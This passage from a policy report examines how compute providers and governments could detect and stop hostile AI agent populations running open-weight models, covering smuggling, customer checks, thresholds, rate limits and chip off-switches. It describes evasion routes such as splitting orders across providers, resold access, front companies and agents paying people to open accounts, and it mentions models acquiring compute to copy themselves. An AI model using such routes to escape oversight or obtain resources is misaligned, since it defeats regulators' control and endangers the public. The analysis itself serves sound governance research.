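These examples only illustrate capacity, since the buyers probably use many of the chips for training and ordinary business. A 3% leak may be tolerable if the aim is to keep hostile agents outnumbered, but not if the aim is to cap them at 10,000.

Trade records provide separate evidence. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion. If the servers in that gap held as much computing power per dollar as the ones in the Supermicro case, they would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The same chips could appear in both this estimate and the 660,000 estimate. The gap is also indirect evidence, because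 countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons.

Customs officers intercept some shipments. In June 2026, Malaysian officers seized 72 server units with AI chips, worth S$16.7 million, at Kuala Lumpur's airport (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Another seizure, announced in October, involved a $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Together, the two shipments were worth less than 1% of the $3.2 billion gap. This comparison gives a sense of scale but not an interception rate, because the seizures came later than the trade in those records.

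Smuggling can also supply chips on the scale that a group of hostile agents would need. Epoch AI cites a Chinese dealer who told reporters in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. By the AgentPerf figures, 10,000 agents need about 174 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so one such order could support them if it consisted of GB300s. An order of 300 older H200s would run only about 420 agents.

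Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A well-funded company can pay that, but agents that must cover their own costs may not be able to. In the earlier numerical example of a self-sustaining population, a 50% rise in running costs turned rapid growth into decline. Even controls that some smugglers evade may therefore stop groups with thin profit margins, although a group can avoid the higher price by renting chips legally in another country.

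Counting chips has revealed some of the gaps. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reports that Megaspeed's complicated ownership may include ties to China. An inventory like this can show that chips have gone missing, but it can't recover them or identify who is using them.

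Even when chips are where they should be, it may not be obvious who is using them. According to The Business Times, the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center for the Chinese company Alibaba. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Kratsios is right, the controls didn't prevent Moonshot from training a model that completed AISI's simulated network attack.

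### Whether more people have been harmed

The polls mentioned earlier found no detectable rise in cyber incidents among American adults, but they can rule out only a large increase. *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* (Falkman Olsson and Edelman, 2026) compares a June poll, taken around the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with one from September. Criminals were already using AI before June, so the comparison can't measure the total effect of AI on cybercrime.

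A poll can also miss a substantial number of new victims. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) surveyed 2,015 adults through the same polling company, Ipsos. If the two cyber polls were about that size and 10% of adults reported an incident in June, a rise of less than about two percentage points (roughly five million American adults) could easily be due to chance.

Survey questions about losses are also more informative than questions about attempts. In a spring 2026 survey of 4,682 adults, Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found that about nine in ten had encountered a cyberattack or an attempted scam, while 17% had lost money to a scam. The share who have ever encountered an attempt can't rise much further, even if criminals send many more messages.

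The evidence of more work on defense is clearer. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organizations published about 1,550 serious software flaws in June, more than three times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic and OpenAI were using their models to find flaws in important software so its makers could fix them. But published fixes can also help attackers, as Epoch AI's Firefox tests showed.

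Z.ai tried to give defenders a head start with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Z.ai also said its models had found more than 2,400 software flaws. Two weeks may be enough to fix some of them, but at the baseline rates in Commey's model of head starts, a two-week head start gives defenders only a 9% chance of being ready before the release.

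## What compute providers and governments can check and stop

Anyone who runs a large open-weight model without owning the hardware has to rent it from a provider, which can ask who they are, keep records and switch the machines off. Providers already have these powers because they need them to bill customers and fight fraud. The powers work fairly well against a customer already identified as dangerous. Finding that customer is much harder, because from the outside a server running hostile agents looks like one running coding agents.

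### Customer checks

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed requiring companies that rent out AI chips to establish who their customers are, as banks must. A provider would collect a customer's company registration, directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company), compare them with government registers, and ask in general terms what the compute was for. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over export controls, because a provider can stop renting out a chip at any moment but nobody can recall one after shipping it abroad.

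The paper proposes the scheme for training and leaves inference out of scope. It suggests that checks begin at about the compute used to train a model like GPT-4, commonly estimated at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a customer would have to rent about 630 of them for a year to reach that threshold. At the AgentPerf rate for H200s, that many chips could run nearly 900 agents. A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast, so 250 of them would take a year to reach the threshold, and they could run more than 14,000 agents.

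A lower threshold would catch smaller populations but require paperwork from more ordinary companies. As an indication of the cost, Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime. Such rules also do little unless regulators enforce them. US regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules for banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

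An identity check intrudes only modestly on privacy if it applies only to large customers, because the provider learns who they are without seeing what they do. The check misses anyone who owns the hardware, rents in a country without such rules or uses a stolen account. A front company whose director has a clean record may also pass.

Egan and Heim noticed early on that a customer might not be a person. They mention a model that acquires compute to copy itself, like a computer worm, and they want providers to verify that every customer is a real legal entity. Identity checks probably help most here because they make it harder for a self-sustaining population of agents to replace the accounts it loses, but the agents could still pay somebody to sign up for them.

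### What a provider can record

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed a broader role for providers, who would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell them and enforce rules by refusing service. Once anyone can download a model, protecting it from theft no longer matters, but the other three jobs still do.

Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers and read the privacy policies of others to find out what providers could check. The table summarizes their findings about companies that rent out machines.

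| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, at some cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, at some cost in speed |
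| Model, code and data | No, by design | Not applicable |

A company that hosts a model and sells access to it can read the prompts because it has to process them. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for 30 days by default and Google keeps them for 90, though OpenAI lets some approved customers opt out. Someone who doesn't want a company reading their agents' instructions can instead rent a bare server and install an open-weight model on it.

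Records are most useful after an attack. If the group that attacked Taiwan's government rented its chips, for example, billing records might lead investigators to whoever paid. Heim and colleagues suggest giving regulators general usage figures on request and keeping the detailed records confidential unless an enforcement case needs them. This limits the intrusion on customers' privacy, but someone still has to store the records. They also won't help investigators if the renter used a stolen name and credit card.

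### Telling one workload from another

The next step after keeping records is to work out what the chips are doing. Large training runs are fairly easy to recognize because they use tens of thousands of chips at a steady rate, with regular traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet. Researchers have trained software to recognize AI jobs from this sort of data, using more than 3,000 jobs recorded on a cluster at MIT. The software was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model.

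Heim and colleagues doubt that such software would do as well in a commercial data center. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and even a 5% error rate may be too high if every error means reporting an innocent customer. Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody has systematically tested the method on customers trying to disguise their work.

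Heim and colleagues think providers could probably recognize large-scale inference too. But providers would learn very little about a customer from this, because a great many lawful customers rent chips for inference. A coding agent and an agent breaking into a network both alternate between short bursts of writing and pauses while their tools run. The chips do the same arithmetic on the same weights for both, and removing a model's refusals doesn't noticeably change the load.

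Hostile customers are rare, so even a good test would mostly flag lawful ones. Suppose a provider had 10,000 customers running agents, 10 of them criminals, and a test that caught 95% of criminals and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else. No such test exists, but if one did, it would flag nine or ten criminals and about 500 lawful customers, so 98% of the resulting investigations would be of innocent people.

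Providers do have a few better clues. Heim and colleagues propose asking large customers to declare what they are doing, then comparing the declaration with the technical data. This would catch a customer who claims to be rendering films while running a language model around the clock. It would miss a fraud ring that registers as a customer-service startup, because the ring's usage would match its declaration. Tips from victims and police are probably more valuable than anything the provider can measure, at least for small operations.

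Providers could also have customers prove what they are running. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can certify which program is running without revealing the data. In principle, a customer could use this to show that they were running an approved model with its filters in place. But the same technology can hide a customer's work completely, and Egan and Heim note that some providers already sell it for this purpose. Attackers won't volunteer for certification, and if governments made it compulsory for large customers, they would in effect be licensing which models people may run. Researchers who modify open-weight models would then need permission.

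Providers could also inspect prompts, which would come closest to revealing a customer's purpose. *Beyond Training* compares this with monitoring people's communications and says it is unresolved whether existing privacy laws would permit such inspection at the level of detail needed. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that poorly designed compute controls could threaten privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power. Those risks seem considerably greater for monitoring every agent's activity than for counting chips.

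### Thresholds and split orders

Because it is hard to tell what compute is being used for, most proposals use the amount of compute to decide whom to examine. By the earlier capacity estimates, 10,000 agents on new hardware would need fewer than 1,000 chips, so a reporting threshold of 1,000 chips would miss them. A lower threshold helps only if customers can't stay under it by splitting their orders.

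The table shows how many providers a customer would need to stay below each of two possible thresholds at every provider. It uses the AgentPerf rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, except that the last row assumes one eight-chip server.

| Operation | Chips | Providers needed, threshold of 1,000 | Providers needed, threshold of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 agents on H200s | 7,100 | 8 | 72 |
| 100,000 agents on GB300s | 1,740 | 2 | 18 |
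| 10,000 agents on GB300s | 174 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 agents, as in the attack on Taiwan | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Someone running 10,000 agents on GB300s could stay under even the 100-chip threshold by opening just one extra account. Splitting the order barely slows the agents, because each server that holds a copy of the model can run its share of them without a connection to the other servers.

Bank customers used the same trick when banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. They spread their deposits over several days or accounts, a practice known as structuring, which Congress eventually made a crime. A similar law for compute would let prosecutors punish a split order, but only after someone had detected it.

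Detecting orders split across providers requires combining the providers' data. Egan and Heim suggest a system for sharing information, but they note that US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other, and they ask the government for guidance. A government office could add up the orders instead, but it would also need reports on customers below the threshold, since those are the orders it would be trying to match. Catching more split orders would therefore mean putting more small, law-abiding customers in a government database.

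Resale also makes customers harder to check. A company may rent 500 chips and sell access to a hundred customers of its own, while the data center's owner sees only one tenant of ordinary size. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate subletting where relevant. Otherwise, the simplest way to avoid a customer check is to buy access from a company that has already passed one.

Thresholds are therefore reasonably good at catching large populations on old or badly managed hardware, but poor at catching skilled operators with new chips. They could still be worth having, because each extra provider an operator uses is another company that might notice something and requires another fake identity. An operator who needs 18 false companies has many more chances to make a mistake.

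### Limits on rented capacity

A provider can also restrict every customer a little instead of trying to identify the dangerous ones. Companies that host models already do this with rate limits. *Beyond Training* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic allowed new customers 50 requests per minute and customers in its fourth tier up to 4,000.

These limits roughly determine how many agents an account can run at once. A typical AgentPerf turn produces 150 tokens, which takes about four seconds at 35 tokens per second, and the agent then waits about a second for its tool. Each agent therefore makes about 11 requests per minute. A limit of 50 requests per minute would support four or five such agents, and a limit of 4,000 would support about 350. A separate limit on input tokens might allow fewer. Anyone with several accounts can multiply these numbers, so a rate limit's effectiveness depends on how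 well the provider checks identity.

Rate limits don't reveal anything about a customer's work, and most small users never reach them, but they slow down a lawful company that suddenly becomes popular. Providers can't apply them inside a rented server, where customers can send their own copy of a model as many requests as the chips can handle. There, the provider can only limit the number of chips, perhaps starting new customers with a few and allowing more as they build a history.

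Chip makers can also impose limits, even on hardware they have already sold. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia set its cloud partners a 51% non-Chinese quota. Cloud companies have a strong reason to comply because they want Nvidia's next generation of chips. The quota depends on customers' nationality, so it does not stop hostile customers from other countries. If Nvidia wanted, it could use the same commercial pressure to get providers to check customers even where governments don't require it.

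### Cutting off service

Once a provider knows which customer is responsible, it can close that customer's account. Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible, and providers do it routinely. Closing the account stops all the agents on its machines at once, whatever model they are running and however thoroughly somebody has removed its safeguards.

Heim and colleagues found that providers can't currently stop a particular model from running on rented machines without looking at the customer's code or data. Suppose governments learned that GLM-5.3 had a dangerous ability that nobody had noticed before release. Companies that sell access to the model could withdraw it the same day, but companies that rent out servers wouldn't know which of their customers had a copy. They could ask their customers, or cut off everyone who might be running it, which would shut down a good part of the AI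 industry.

Closing an account by mistake also does more harm than misapplying a milder control, because a lawful company may lose its whole service. A provider therefore needs good evidence, or at least a quick appeal process. Heim and colleagues mention less drastic measures, such as stopping one suspicious job or reducing a customer's chips during an investigation, but these can warn a hostile customer to move elsewhere. Ansari notes that a provider has no control over hardware on the customer's own premises.

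### Twenty controls and whom they stop

The fullest attempt to assess controls on inference is *Beyond Training*, which Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, published in September 2026. The paper collects twenty mechanisms from research papers and from the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and rates the readiness of each on a four-level scale. The top rating means a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. "Near-term" means two or three years of further work, "requires R&D" means five to ten, and "speculative" means the mechanism exists only as an idea.

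| Purpose | Technology in commercial use | Not yet in use |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Counting tokens; counting reasoning and cached tokens separately; tracking the region that serves a request; linking requests to an account | Logging which experts a model uses (near-term); measuring energy per request (speculative) |
| Verification | Signing tool calls; reporting test results; logging retrieved sources; showing the model's reasoning | Certifying what ran in a protected part of a chip (near-term); mathematical proofs that a given model produced an output, and hardware certificates for each output (both require R&D) |
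| Enforcement | Licensing access; filtering outputs; restricting regions; rate limits; permissions for agents' actions; isolating agents' tools; suspending service | None |

Fifteen of the twenty are in the middle column, which means only that the technology exists. Anthropic and Google, for example, sign parts of their models' output so that their own systems can detect tampering, but an outside inspector can't yet use those signatures to establish who produced a given output.

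The more useful part of the review covers which adversaries each mechanism would stop. Ansari considers adversaries with low, medium and high resources, where high means a state or something close to it. Each could be the model's developer, the organization running the model, a user sending it requests, or someone who has modified it. The next table shows how many mechanisms Ansari rates as adequate against two of these roles.

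| Adversary's resources | User of a model someone else runs | Organization running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Existing controls mostly protect hosted models from their users. Open weights put an attacker in the right-hand column, because someone who installs Kimi K3 on a rented server is the organization running the model. That person counts the tokens, sets the filters and decides whether to keep logs. Ansari rates 17 of 20 mechanisms as inadequate against a state that runs the model itself, and the other three (protected execution, signed tool calls and rate limits) as partial.

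Modifying a model can defeat its refusals and other safeguards that depend on its own behavior. Separate filters, rate limits and account suspensions can still work if someone other than the attacker controls the platform. This is a good argument for running open-weight models on hosted services where possible, but it is no reason for an attacker to use one.

Ansari's ratings also cover only large commercial providers. They exclude home computers and self-hosted open-weight models, except as cases where the mechanisms work less well. So even the nine adequate ratings against a poorly resourced organization overstate how well the mechanisms would work against a gang with its own server.

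The ratings are one person's judgments. A second rater independently assessed the readiness of seven mechanisms chosen at random. The two agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two, where the second rater was more cautious. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. With only seven items, one changed answer would shift either number considerably. The second rater also didn't check Ansari's ratings of the mechanisms against adversaries, which matter more here. But the finding about states doesn't depend much on exact scores, because a state with its own data center and a downloaded model needs nothing from the companies whose controls Ansari rated.

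### Registers, location checks and off-switches

Governments would have to control chips directly when cloud companies have no control over the hardware. Ansari's companion review from April 2026 rates twenty ways to control chips on the same scale.

A chip register is one of the simpler measures. Each advanced chip would have a unique number, and owners would report every sale until the chip was scrapped. Fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023, so governments could start the register there. It would intrude little on privacy if it covered only data-center chips. The register would show who should have each chip, and an inspection could then reveal that it is missing, as with the 50,000 chips that Nvidia's inventory didn't find at Megaspeed. The register wouldn't show who rents a chip or what they run on it.

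Location checks would reveal some diversions without an inspector. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server's challenge in 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 km of the server (300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2). An owner can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers around the world would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could answer the challenges.

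Checking where chips are located is cheap and, for export control, probably well worth doing. It doesn't stop a criminal who rents chips in Virginia, because those chips are where they should be. Governments can also look for undeclared data centers by their power use and heat, but the GB300 chips running 10,000 agents draw less than 250 kilowatts even at full rated power, which is far too little to stand out.

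More ambitious designs would build the control into the chip. The chip could count its own operations and stop at a limit, or it could require a new digital license periodically and slow to 1% of its normal speed if none arrived. One design puts 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. They would fit easily, since together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

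Time is a bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began at the end of 2026, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By the end of 2025, the equivalent of 20 million H100s was already on the market without this technology. Those chips will become less useful as models grow, but they will still be able to run today's models.

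Off-switches would also give whoever issues the licenses power over other countries' economies. Ansari considers that objection harder to overcome than the engineering problems. Requiring several governments to agree before disabling a chip would reduce the danger but slow any response to an attack. Someone would still have to decide which chips to disable. A counter inside the chip wouldn't help with that decision, because it measures how much work the chip does, and hostile agents do the same amount of work as anyone else's.

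Another proposal would limit the connections between groups of chips so that nobody can assemble a huge cluster for training. This would barely affect agents, because an operator can keep each copy of a model within one permitted group and run as many separate groups as they can get.

### What the law requires now

Very little of this is law, and hardly any of the law concerns inference. *Beyond Training* compares the training thresholds in the European Union's AI Act, the revoked US executive order of 2023 and the UK's emerging voluntary code, and finds that none of them imposes duties on inference. The EU's threshold puts duties on the company that provides a model, however many copies other people run. It also misses some capable models. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap* that DeepSeek-R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 but took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to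 train, roughly a third of the EU threshold.

Caparelli Piochi proposes that companies declare the largest amount of reasoning their customers can request and test models at that level. For open-weight models, the proposal relies instead on a statement in the model card, the document published alongside the weights. This would let defenders know what to expect from a model, but it wouldn't restrict anyone running the model, because people with the weights set their own limits.

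US export controls have not covered published model weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, introduced the first US control on weights but applied it only to certain advanced closed-weight models. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework. In November 2026 it formally removed most of the framework, including the category for model weights.

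Customer checks came closer to becoming law. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Heim and colleagues saw this proposal and the 2023 executive order as the start of the role they had in mind for providers. The proposal lost much of its momentum when the order was revoked in January 2025, and the department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. It would have covered foreign customers who rent servers from American providers to run open-weight models, but not American customers.

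The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 goes further in one respect. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to prevent people from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on shipping chips. This is a considerable change, because the bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

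Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies when a data center later changes its use of the chips. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a license.

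"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 15,824, and about 760 H100s reach the threshold. A GB300 scores about 60,000 on its fast 4-bit arithmetic, so 200 of them reach it. At the AgentPerf rates, a Chinese company could run about 1,060 agents on H200s or 11,500 on GB300s and stay below the threshold.

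American regulators have changed their view of how much compute is a lot. The 2025 framework allowed shipments of up to 26.9 million units per recipient each year, or about 1,700 H100s. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes this as a low amount of compute that posed no significant risk to national security.

The November rule does not distinguish between training and inference, so it also covers running open-weight models. Whether it applies depends on where the customer is headquartered. A criminal group in Europe could rent ten times the threshold without triggering the rule, and a Chinese group could try to hide behind a company with a parent elsewhere. The threshold applies to one data center or to several linked ones that operate as a unit, so a customer can apparently stay below it by renting from unconnected data centers.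 Smaller uses, such as the eight agents in Taiwan, fall far below the threshold.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Some deals with American-owned companies are exempt, but exporters have to report them. The licenses and reports should give the US government something like a partial register of the advanced chips sent to those countries.

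The main bills before Congress focus on developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This requirement could keep an American model's weights from spreading, but it couldn't do much about weights that people had already downloaded, and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

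According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's government proposed export controls in October on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for future open-source exports. Officials might use it to slow some releases, but it wouldn't affect anyone already running Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

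| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach someone running a downloaded model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU training threshold | In force | No |
| US control on model weights | Removed | No, it covered only closed models |
| US customer checks for cloud companies | Proposed in 2024, apparently never final | It would have, for foreign customers of American providers |
| US rule on remote access | In force | Yes, for large customers with headquarters in China and other embargoed countries |
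| US bills on frontier AI | Pending | Mostly no, they act on developers and releases |
| China's export draft | Pending | No |

The only measure in force that covers inference on rented chips was written to slow a rival country, and it applies regardless of what the agents are doing. To comply, data centers must identify the ultimate owners of their large customers and add up the compute those customers use across linked sites. The same procedures could support a general customer check, which would require much the same information from every customer above the threshold, wherever it is headquartered.
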